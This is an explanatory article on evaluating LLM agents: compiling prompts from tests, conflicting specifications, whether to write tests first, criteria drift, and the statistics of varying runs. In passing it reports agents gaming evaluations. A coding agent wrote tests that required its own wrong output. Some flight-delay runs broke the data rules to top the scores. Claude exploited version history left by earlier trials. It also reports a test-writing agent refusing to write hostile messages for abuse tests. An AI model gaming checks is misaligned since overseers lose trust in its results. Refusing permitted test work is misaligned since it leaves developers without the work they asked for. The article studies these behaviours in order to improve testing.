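The mutation score averaged 96% for first versions and 100% for revised ones. A run typically cost two to three dollars and took 30 to 60 minutes per version. For a small agent with a detailed specification, a run is cheap and quick enough to repeat whenever a rule changes.

The revised versions did much worse than the first ones, and the averages understate the drop because they leave out the five runs that never compiled. Counting those runs as zero would lower the hidden pass rate from 78% to 45%, which is too harsh because the unfinished prompts passed nearly all their visible tests and would probably have passed many hidden ones too. But a team that revises its specification once can't count on getting one of the successful runs.

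Even in the runs that compiled, the revised support agent passed every visible test but failed more than a third of the hidden ones. It kept 94% of its old behaviour, so most of the failures probably come from either its new handling of abusive messages or mistakes in the new hidden tests.

Rehan didn't compare TDAD with other automatic ways of improving prompts, or run it without the hidden tests or the faulty prompts. The starting prompts passed between 0% and 90% of their visible tests, so the loop clearly improved them, but the experiment doesn't show how much each part of the loop contributed. The specifications were also small, with 10 to 14 decision points each.

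### When fixing one test breaks another

Six of the 24 runs failed to compile, five of them on revised specifications. Rehan attributes two of those five to conflicting tests and three to running out of rounds. The four failed runs with usable logs came close to passing all visible tests, with one passing 52 of 53 and another 48 of 49. The editing agent often fixed one test and broke another, then fixed the second and broke the first. Rehan traces this to ambiguous wording in the specification, which the test-writing agent had read in two ways.

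It is easy to write a specification that contradicts itself. A shop's specification might state that faulty items get a refund at any time, and elsewhere that staff must approve every refund after thirty days. For a kettle that leaks on day thirty-one, one test could require the agent to refund the customer immediately and another could require it to wait for staff approval. Each test follows from a sentence in the specification, but no prompt can make the agent pass both.

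The published specification for the data-analysis agent has a similar problem. One policy tells the agent to ask a clarifying question when a request lacks a time period. But the guidance for writing tests lists "What is the total revenue?" as a clear request, even though it has no time period. An agent that answers this question without asking for a period would pass a test based on the guidance but fail one based on the policy.

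Rehan expects that more rounds or a person's clarification would fix the failed runs. More rounds may help if the editing agent hasn't yet found the right wording. They can't reconcile two contradictory tests, although an agent whose behaviour varies might pass both once by luck. Rehan also suggests letting the editing agent send a conflict to a new test-writing agent, which would see the specification and a summary of the failure but not the hidden tests. This would resolve the conflict, but a model would then decide whether the shop pays for the kettle.

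Taking the conflict to the owner would be better, because the conflict shows exactly which sentence needs a decision. For example, the first version of the support specification told the agent to explain why it couldn't cancel an order and to "offer ticket", which could mean opening a support ticket or only mentioning the possibility. The revised version tells the agent to offer a ticket in its message but not to open one.

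### A misreading that every test shares

Ambiguous wording causes a conflict only if the test-writing agent reads it in more than one way. Suppose a shop's specification allows refunds "within thirty days", and the owner means thirty days from delivery, but the test-writing agent counts from the order date in every test. The editing agent produces a prompt that also counts from the order date, and the prompt passes all the visible and hidden tests. When a customer asks to return an unwanted kettle with no fault, which she ordered 33 days ago and received 29 days ago, the agent wrongly refuses the refund.

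Hidden tests can't reveal this mistake, because they come from the same model reading the same document. They show whether the prompt works on cases the editing agent hasn't seen, but not whether the document matches what the owner wants. Liang and colleagues make the general point that hiding tests from a system doesn't ensure that their expected answers are right. They add that related models can agree because they share a misreading, and that generating more checks may just repeat the same missing assumption.

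*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a coding agent that wrote both the tests and the program for a small reporting tool. The program added the number of employees to a total in dollars, and one of the tests required that wrong total. In other runs, the tests got their "expected" answer by running the same code again, which comes close to the shortcut that Beck warns against. The agents had been told to write each test first, but that alone didn't prevent the problem. The article also argues that seeing a test fail proves little unless someone checks why it failed.

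One remedy it describes is for a person to review each test before the agent writes the code. Reading all 92 tests for a support agent would take a while, but the shop owner could review a dozen cases written in plain language instead of code, including the kettle that arrived four days after the customer ordered it, and mark each decision as right or wrong. Liang and colleagues describe research on code generation in which people accept, reject or correct examples in this way, adding information that the original description lacked. They caution that some of those experiments replaced the person with a reference program that always gives the right answer, which a shop owner may not be able to do.

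Real complaints provide evidence from outside the document. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a version of TDD that starts with a complaint. The developer takes the customer's input from the conversation record, writes a test that reproduces the failure, and changes the agent until the test passes. The customer with the 29-day-old kettle would probably complain, and her complaint would expose the confusion about dates. But it wouldn't settle what the shop's rule should be, because customers also complain about correct refusals. The shop also learns about the problem only after it has turned somebody away.

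### Faults that a suite misses

TDAD's high mutation scores may not settle the worry about weak tests, but the faulty prompts did expose gaps. In one of three runs, the first suite for the data-analysis agent missed a prompt that led the agent to invent numbers. In both successful first runs for the incident-response agent, the suite missed a prompt that led the agent to skip looking up the official procedure. The revised suites caught both faults.

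However, each agent faced only five to seven kinds of fault, and most of these broke a rule stated in the specification. The published files also list the planned faults alongside the rules, so if the test-writing agent reads the whole file, it has a list of the faults its tests must catch. Rehan also acknowledges that discarding faulty prompts whose fault never shows may make a suite look better than it is, since some of those prompts may point to real gaps.

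Suites do worse on larger sets of faults from other sources. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 faulty versions of ten multi-agent systems. Each version had a single change, such as a missing handover between agents, a broken tool or a missing ban on using a tool. They ran every test three times on both the original and the faulty version and took the majority result. The best of three ordinary suites, a set of quick checks like those a developer might write, detected 72% of the faults when detection meant a change in the tools and handovers the agents used, and 56% when it meant a forbidden tool call.

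Missing bans were the hardest faults to detect, and the three suites caught only between 19% and 28% of them. In an airline's customer-service system, for example, the agent that answers general questions may not change a passenger's seat. Removing this ban affects almost no ordinary requests, so a suite made up of them still passes. In this experiment, the agent had no access to the forbidden tool even after the ban was removed. The low figures therefore show how rarely the suites tested forbidden actions, not how many harmful actions would go undetected. Kahani and Bagherzadeh also built a suite with a test for every agent, tool, handover and ban, and it caught every fault. This was almost guaranteed, since they had designed the tests around the same elements that they altered. Still, the result suggests that the shop's suite should include, for each forbidden action, a test that invites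 the agent to take it.

A good suite should also ignore changes that don't matter. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes both faulty prompts that leave out an instruction and harmless ones that use synonyms or reorder sentences. If the shop changes "check identity first" to "verify identity first" and a test starts failing, the test may depend too closely on the wording.

None of these methods can find a rule that is missing from the specification. If the shop has no policy on fourteen-month-old kettles, for example, nobody can write a prompt that breaks that policy.

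### Qualities that resist a precise test

TDAD works best for rules that a program can check, such as calling the identity tool before the refund tool or keeping a planted piece of private data out of the reply. Rehan accepts that an instruction like "be empathetic" is hard to test this way. Two experienced members of the shop's staff could disagree about whether the same reply was kind or gushing, so the task would fail the condition that two experts reach the same verdict.

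The shop could test some parts of empathy separately. A program can check that the reply mentions the leak, or that the agent doesn't ask for an order number the customer has already given. The compilation loop would then revise the prompt to pass those checks. An instruction to begin every reply with an apology for the leak would pass, but the apology would sound absurd to a customer who only wants to know where to send a parcel. Adding her message to the suite would rule out that particular shortcut. An AI model with a written rubric could judge the rest, as in the refund example from Anthropic's guide, but the result would depend on how well the model's judgments match those of the shop's staff.

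Rehan found that the test-writing agent's safety training made it avoid truly hostile or profane messages, even when writing tests for abuse detection. The revised support specification therefore gives it insults and threats to use and tells it not to censor itself. Rehan still recommends using messages collected by people for these cases. If a shop relied only on generated tests, its agent might never be tested on abusive customers.

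## Whether the tests can come first

A shop that writes tests for a refund agent before building it must first decide what a good refund looks like. Anthropic's engineers advise teams to write tests first. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, mostly advise against it. The two sides disagree largely about whether people know what they want before they see what an agent does.

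### The case for writing tests first

Anthropic argues that writing a test forces a team to say what success means. Without one, a team can spend weeks on a feature that seems to work in early trials and then disappoints people whose expectations nobody had written down. Early in a project, the team can turn requirements into test cases fairly naturally, but later it has to work backwards from a running system, which is harder. After a year of automated refunds, the shop's staff may no longer remember whether somebody decided that the agent should offer vouchers first or it just happened to start doing so.

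Early tests make people who read a brief differently settle on one reading, and they also help a team judge new models. Anthropic often builds features that work only passably today, betting that models will handle them well in a few months. Tests for such a feature start with a low pass rate, and the team reruns them when a new model arrives to see whether the bet has paid off. Anthropic's engineers estimate that teams with evals can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Notes on a 2025 conference talk, published by AI Engineer, include similar advice to keep an eval for a feature that does not work yet.

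The guide supports this with experience and examples, but it doesn't compare teams that worked in different orders. Some of its examples count against writing evals first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and users. Its team added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. The makers of Bolt, an agent that builds apps, also started on evals after they had many users. For a first suite, the guide recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks "drawn from real failures", which a team can collect only after something has failed.

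### The case for reading transcripts first

Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" on hamel.dev when asked whether developers should write evaluators before they implement features. They argue that a language model can fail in endless ways that nobody can list in advance, whereas ordinary software fails in fairly predictable ways. A team that tries will get stuck deciding what to measure, or will measure things that make no difference to users.

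They would rather start from errors the team has found, and their method for finding them is error analysis. The FAQ that Husain (2026), in the feed that carries *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, publishes with Shankar sets out the steps:

1. Collect about 100 varied transcripts. A team without users can generate requests and run them through the agent.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read at least 30 and write free-form notes on whatever looks wrong. Beginners should note the first failure in each transcript, because one early mistake often causes several later ones.
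3. Group the notes into types of failure and count them.
4. Let an AI agent search the remaining transcripts for similar cases, check its suggestions, and continue until new transcripts stop changing the list.

The team waits until then to decide which failures are worth testing automatically. The notes on the refund agent might show 14 conversations in which it asked for an order number the customer had already given, and one in which it misread a date. The shop might fix the date problem with a line of code and write a test for the repeated question.

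Husain and Shankar want a person to read the first 30 transcripts without help because an agent's guesses can bias the reader. A checklist can also bias reviewers, who may concentrate on its items and overlook a problem that isn't on it. In their example, a refund agent correctly passes cases to staff as the policy requires, so a test written from the policy would pass every conversation. The team might realize only after reading several of them that the process infuriates customers.

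In September 2026, Husain tried a new Anthropic tool for building evals on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool listed several possible failures and asked him to choose one to test, recommending the rules for transferring calls. He hadn't yet read the conversations, so he couldn't tell whether transfers were a real problem. The tool still found genuine issues that other automatic approaches had missed, and its author told Husain he would revise it. Husain complained that he had wanted help exploring the conversations before committing to a test. He and Shankar make the same complaint about evaluation tools in general in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), and Husain's *Automating Error Analysis* (2026) calls writing a rubric before anyone has looked at data a common mistake.

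Husain and Shankar still support evaluation, and report spending 60% to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. They also make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as "never mention competitors". In Yang's *How to Build Better AI Evals with Claude Code in 5 Steps* (2026), an account of an interview with the pair, they call rules set in advance "top-down" evals and failures found in outputs "bottom-up" evals. They judged Yang's many top-down evals strong, including a length limit for each summary point, but he lacked bottom-up ones.

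Their argument from unpredictable failure has a gap, however, because a test can check the final result without anyone predicting how an agent might get it wrong. If the database must show one $40 payment to the right card, the test fails whether the agent misread the order, paid twice or forgot to pay. The shop does still need to know the complete result it wants, including what must stay unchanged. The evidence on that point comes mainly from a study that Shankar led.

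### How people's criteria changed as they graded

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build tests for a language model's output. All nine had built products with such models. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been asked to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names. Participants could change the task or the prompt, and three did.

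The participants worked for up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria. The user can edit or delete these and add others. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, either as code or as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks. Six participants started with the suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions, and two graded some outputs first.

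Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for instance, had required every extracted item to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes dropped the "#" from a hashtag and listed "Nike" as a name, and began to wonder whether that was acceptable. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

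Shankar and colleagues named the effect criteria drift. They describe a circle in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. People who started by grading still revised their criteria later and sometimes went back to change their marks. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

The hashtag rule also shows a limit to Anthropic's claim that tests settle differing readings. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted "Nike" left out entirely if it came from "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the "#" character and so suited only the second. Two colleagues could have agreed on that test in advance without noticing that they read the rule differently.

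At the end, participants rated their agreement that the checks matched their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The nine ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

They conclude from this that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. The study supports a weaker claim, that a good part of the standard was available in advance and drift affected the rest. GPT-4 had derived suggested criteria from the prompt alone, and eight of the nine participants were pleased to find that these reflected what they wanted. The participants also had little reason to arrive with firm views, because they were working on somebody else's task and had no customers to answer to. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have settled the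 criteria, which they compare to law that courts keep refining as new cases arrive, but they didn't test this.

### What a person's choice of criteria added

The same paper compares EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates criteria and checks without asking anyone. The comparison used 84 medical conversation summaries that had to leave out personal information and 100 product descriptions that had to leave out bad reviews. Two of the researchers graded every output, and the table compares the systems' sets of checks with those grades.

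| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

With criteria chosen by people, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad product descriptions, compared with 24 for SPADE, and used fewer than half as many checks. One reason was that EvalGen used an AI judge to decide whether a description was entirely positive, while SPADE had written code to search for phrases such as "never order". On the medical summaries, EvalGen needed fewer checks but caught no more bad outputs than SPADE, and both missed two-thirds of them.

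This comparison is weaker support for human involvement than it looks. The researchers supplied EvalGen's criteria, so the product result may partly reflect how well they knew their own standards. EvalGen also selects checks by a different method, which could account for some of the gain. SPADE had an advantage too, since it could use all the grades and EvalGen only 16 per task. The experiment also provides little evidence about when to write criteria, because it never compared criteria that a person wrote before seeing outputs with criteria written afterwards.

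### Learning, or fitting the standard to the output

A change in criteria may be an improvement. The shop owner who reads ten conversations and realizes that customers hate repeating their order number has learned something about good service. But if she starts with the rule that the agent must always check identity, sees that it does so in most conversations, and decides that is enough, she has lowered her standard to fit the agent, much as the two participants did with proper nouns.

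Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied this more directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. Each participant read three requests, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers to each request and revised or added criteria. Five language models did the same.

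The experts had a lot to say about substance before they saw any answers, but mostly discovered their views on presentation by reading them. One dietitian, for example, wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. Dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria asking for follow-up questions before reading the answers and 0.6 after, while criteria about clear wording rose from none to 4.2.

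Some later additions did concern substance. One dietitian added a ban on the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer to a request about weight loss recommended diets she considered potentially harmful. Husain and Shankar expect people to miss this kind of error in advance. But she probably held that view of the diets already, and seeing the answer reminded her to write it down.

Experts, lay users and models also began to write criteria describing features of the answers they had just seen, such as bullet points or a particular step in a calculation. The models did this most, and their new criteria didn't address missing or wrong content, whereas people's often did. A team that asks a model to write tests from its agent's transcripts may therefore get tests that require what the agent already does.

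Szymanski and colleagues confirm that drift occurs but leave open how much of it is a real change of standards and how much is overfitting, which in machine learning means that a model fits its training examples too closely to work on new ones. They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any output, then letting them review outputs slowly if the budget allows, but they didn't test whether gathering criteria in this order produces better evaluations. Experience from teaching doesn't settle the question either. Szymanski and colleagues cite advice to write marking schemes before reading students' work, while Shankar and colleagues cite research showing that instructors revise theirs as they mark.

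A third study, *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), found similar behaviour with another tool. Fifteen practitioners refined criteria over six tasks and 131 evaluations. They made criteria more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own judgments instead. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest showing people varied examples so that their criteria don't become too narrow. Yang reports that Husain and Shankar similarly told him to compare 10 to 20 past examples before turning a failure into a test.

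A shop owner can check for overfitting by keeping the original criteria and recording a reason for every change. If the reason refers to customers ("they had already given us the number"), the new criterion should make sense for any agent. If the reason is that the agent usually does it this way, she should ask whether she would have accepted the rule before seeing the outputs. She can also test the revised criteria on conversations from a different model. A rule that fits only the first model's habits will probably reject good replies from the second.

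Participants in all three studies judged short texts, where layout and wording matter a lot and several answers can be good. None of the studies involved an agent that takes actions. The owner may well change her mind about how long a reply should be, but the studies give little reason to expect the same about whether a customer should receive two refunds for one kettle.

### Experiments with human programmers

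TDD itself has been studied for longer, but the research offers only limited support for writing tests first. The most favourable results come from *Realizing Quality Improvement Through Test Driven Development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008), a study of three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM. Before release, products built with TDD had 40% to 90% fewer defects for their size than similar projects without it. Managers estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer with TDD. But these were case studies of different teams on different products, so they can't separate the effect of writing tests first from that of having more tests or better programmers.

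In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of the different parts of test-driven development. They analysed 82 records of programming tasks by 39 professionals, measuring how often tests preceded code, how short and how even the cycles of work were, and how much the programmers refactored. Short, even cycles were associated with better and faster work, but whether the test or the code came first made no important difference.

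Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2021) later combined 12 experiments from companies and universities in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*. Programmers who were new to TDD produced slightly better code when they wrote each test just after the matching piece of code rather than before it. The programming task affected quality far more than the method did. The result may not hold for programmers with years of TDD practice.

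The programmers in all these studies worked on specified tasks with right answers, so the research can't show whether people know what they want from an agent. It is evidence against the idea that writing a test first helps by itself. The finding about short cycles probably applies better to agents. A team that writes one test, runs the agent, reads the transcript and then decides on the next test can correct its criteria at every step, while a team that writes 50 tests before its first run gives up that chance. Beck's own version of TDD goes one test at a time.

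### Which tests to write first

Anthropic's premise about stating success holds in a weaker form. Writing a test forces the owner to commit to a definition of success, but her first definition may be incomplete, and she should expect to revise it. Tests also settle differences in interpretation if the people involved know they disagree. The premise about new models holds up best, but it requires only that the tests exist before the next model arrives, so a team could write them after its first prototype without losing anything.

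Husain and Shankar are right that reading transcripts reveals failures and preferences that people don't think of in advance. Their method is weaker for rare failures. If the agent gives away a customer's address in one conversation out of a thousand, there is about a 10% chance that a random batch of 100 will include a case. They recommend targeted searches for rare failures, but nobody can search for leaked addresses without first thinking that the agent might leak them. The shop should write tests for serious harms before customers use the agent.

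The order of work can therefore differ between requirements for the same agent.

| Requirement | Example from the shop | When to write the test |
|---|---|---|
| A rule somebody has already decided | Check identity before paying | Before building |
| A definite final state | One payment of $40 to the right card | Before building |
| A rare but serious harm | Revealing another customer's address | Before building |
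| A capability that current models lack | Judging damage from a blurred photo | Before the next model arrives |
| Tone, length and layout | An apology that doesn't sound absurd | After reading transcripts |
| A weakness of this particular agent | Asking twice for the order number | After finding it |
| A policy nobody has settled | The kettle that fails after fourteen months | After the owner has compared possible outcomes |

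Some requirements belong in two rows. The shop can test "Pass difficult cases to staff" from the start by checking that a $400 refund reaches a person. But the owner may have to read the conversation to notice that the handover left the customer waiting or made them explain everything again.

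## When a varying agent counts as passing

The refund agent may pay for the leaking kettle in one run and ask for a photograph in the next, so a single pass is weak evidence. An agent that gets this complaint right only half the time still has a 50% chance of passing a single run. At the usual 95% confidence level, one pass rules out only success rates below 5%.

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and they treat flakiness as a defect to remove. A developer testing an agent instead has to estimate how often it succeeds and decide how often is enough.

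### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word), and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team that edits its prompt and sees the score rise from 31% to 33% might have seen the same rise by running the old prompt again.

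Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In one run, the agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the problem. A low temperature can also make an agent worse. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since this tests a model that behaves differently from the one in use.

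An agent's average score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent whose overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks passed in one of two runs at temperature zero and failed in the other.

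Some recent results look much steadier. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. In one setup, the agent got full credit on 40 tasks in every run and on five tasks in none, so only five varied. But an agent that succeeds on nearly every task can't vary much between runs, so results may be less steady on harder tasks.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general research tasks. Consistency on each task was scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five identical results score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The average score across tasks was low for every model. Newer models solved more tasks but weren't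 reliably more consistent on both sets of tasks.

An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. This may partly explain why small models often scored as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe an agent's performance over several trials. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In an example from Anthropic's engineers, an agent with a 75% success rate has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three trials.

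| Measure | Formula | p = 0.75, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − 0.25³ = 98% |
| pass^k | p^k | 0.75³ = 42% |

In practice p is unknown, but Bjarnason and colleagues give formulas for estimating both measures when c out of m trials of a task succeeded. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(m, k). Suppose the agent handles the kettle complaint correctly in eight of ten trials. Those ten trials contain 120 possible groups of three. All three trials succeeded in 56 of these groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Only two trials failed, so every group of three includes at least one success and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

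The developer has to do this for each task and then average the results, because agents with the same overall success rate can score differently on either measure. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks. Agent A passes every task a third of the time, while Agent B always passes ten tasks and always fails the other twenty.

| | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 33% | 70% | 4% |
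| Agent B | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Real agents can also rank differently depending on the measure. In the AM-Bench runs with vague instructions, Huang and colleagues found that agents in the Codex harness succeeded more often than those in the NullClaw harness (22.2% vs. 19.9%) and scored higher on pass@3 (36.1% vs. 28.1%) but lower on pass^3 (9.7% vs. 12.1%). The measures can also differ widely for a single agent. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code harness three times on each of 107 planning and optimization problems, and the agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time.

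Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that deal with customers. pass@k is useful only if someone can recognize the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. A programmer can try three patches and keep the one that works, but the shop can't do the same with refunds because each attempt pays out money.

Even where retries are harmless, choosing the highest-scoring run can select one in which the agent cheated. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. After they excluded such runs, keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

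pass^k needs care as well. Agents A and B fail equally many customers if every kind of request is equally common. The difference is that the shop can find out which twenty kinds of request defeat agent B and send them to staff, whereas agent A may fail on anything. The shop therefore needs the average to know how many customers the agent will let down, and pass^k to know whether it can predict which ones.

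### Release rules and how often they err

Suppose the shop releases a new version if it passes at least nine of ten trials. A version with a true success rate of 80% would be released about 38% of the time.

| True success rate | Chance of passing at least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 91% |

The rule passes many agents that fall short of 90% and fails a quarter of those that reach it. Repeating the test after a bad result weakens the rule further. If the shop allows three attempts at the ten-trial test, the 80% agent passes 76% of the time.

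The strength of a no-failures rule depends on the number of runs. After 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence, because an agent that fails 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 50 runs cleanly. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. To show that the agent reveals another customer's address in fewer than 1% of such conversations, the shop would need about 300 runs without a leak. A 1% rate would still mean ten leaks in every thousand conversations of that kind, so a block in the software that fetches addresses is a better safeguard than a longer test.

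*AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. The developer chooses a threshold and calculates a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the results reasonably well. The agent passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and the agent needs more runs. The verdicts below use a threshold of 85%, 50 runs and the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for success rates.

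| Successes in 50 runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 87% to 99% | Pass |
| 45 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 37 | 60% to 84% | Fail |

Any result from 38 to 47 successes is inconclusive. An agent that kept up its 90% success rate would narrowly pass after 200 runs, with 180 successes. But the shop can't keep adding runs and checking the interval until the agent passes, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. *AgentAssay* uses a sequential test, which sets limits in advance that allow for repeated checking and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to pass or fail the agent.

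### Detecting that a new version is worse

Small changes take a surprising number of runs to detect. Say the old version of the refund agent succeeds 80% of the time and the new one 77%. The shop wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall (the test's power), and is willing to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. The usual calculation for two success rates, which *evalci* (2026) provides as a software tool, gives this number of independent runs for each version:

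n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so larger falls take far fewer runs to detect. A fall to 70% takes about 290 runs per version, and a fall to 50% takes about 36. This is why Anthropic's engineers consider a small suite sufficient early in a project, when changes tend to have large effects.

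A few runs are also enough to reveal large differences between agents. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times on program-optimization tasks, and the same agents came first, second and last in every round. Agents that perform similarly are harder to rank. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Results varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the pairings' averages, and comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

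Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out and only the tasks on which the versions disagree matter. If the refund agent's two versions gave different results on 12% of tasks, about 1,000 tasks with one run per version would be enough to detect the three-point fall. Results switched at about that rate between *WatchPoint*'s two runs, so the disagreement rate could hardly be much lower for an agent that varies as much. If every task had the same 80% chance of success, using the same tasks for both versions wouldn't help.

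Miller gives an example of two models whose scores on each question don't vary between runs and have a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that detecting a three-point difference between them takes 969 questions. This appears to be a mistake, because by his own formula the correlation cuts the variance by half, not a third, which lowers the number to about 730.

*The Regression Tax* (2026) uses a paired design to test whether libraries of written "skills" help agents. It covers 486 tasks under four conditions on three combinations of agent and model. It counts the tasks each library fixed separately from the tasks it broke, because a change that fixes 20 tasks and breaks 19 hardly moves the average, even though 19 kinds of request have stopped working. However, each task had only one run per condition, so some tasks that seemed to break may have failed by chance.

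Small suites can miss even consistent improvements. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that an exact paired test can't reach the 5% level unless at least six tasks change in the same direction. With 60 tasks, a method that truly fixed 5% of them and broke none would reach that level only 7.9% of the time. It would take 157 tasks to raise this to 80%.

A shop with 60 tasks can investigate three new failures, even though they fall short of six, by running those three tasks another twenty times on each version and reading the transcripts. If the old version passes the kettle task 20 times out of 20 and the new one passes 11, the shop has found a regression, regardless of the average. The original failures shouldn't count towards the twenty, since the shop picked these tasks because they had just failed.

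### More runs or more tasks

Repeated runs of the kettle task show how reliably the agent handles that kettle, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a customer with a torn coat. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the tasks in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar tasks. An estimate of the wider accuracy needs a larger margin of error, because another equally good set of tasks would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar tasks.

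Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts. With n tasks and K runs of each, it is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

Running each task more times reduces only the error from variation within tasks, while adding tasks also reduces the error from variation between them. Suppose the shop has 50 tasks, with success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and runs each one 20 times. If it treats the results as 1,000 independent trials, it gets a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The correct standard error for performance on similar new tasks is 4.3 points, and even unlimited runs would only lower it to 4.1. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would lower it to 1.6.

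Tasks can also be too similar to count separately. On one reading test, where many questions referred to the same passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Ten versions of the shop's leaking-kettle message would test how the agent handles different wording, but they would count as closer to one refund case than ten.

Trials may also affect one another. Anthropic's engineers warn that leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail together. Shared state can also inflate scores, as in some internal tests where Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. The shop should restore its practice database before every run, because otherwise the second agent to handle the kettle case may find that the refund has already been paid.

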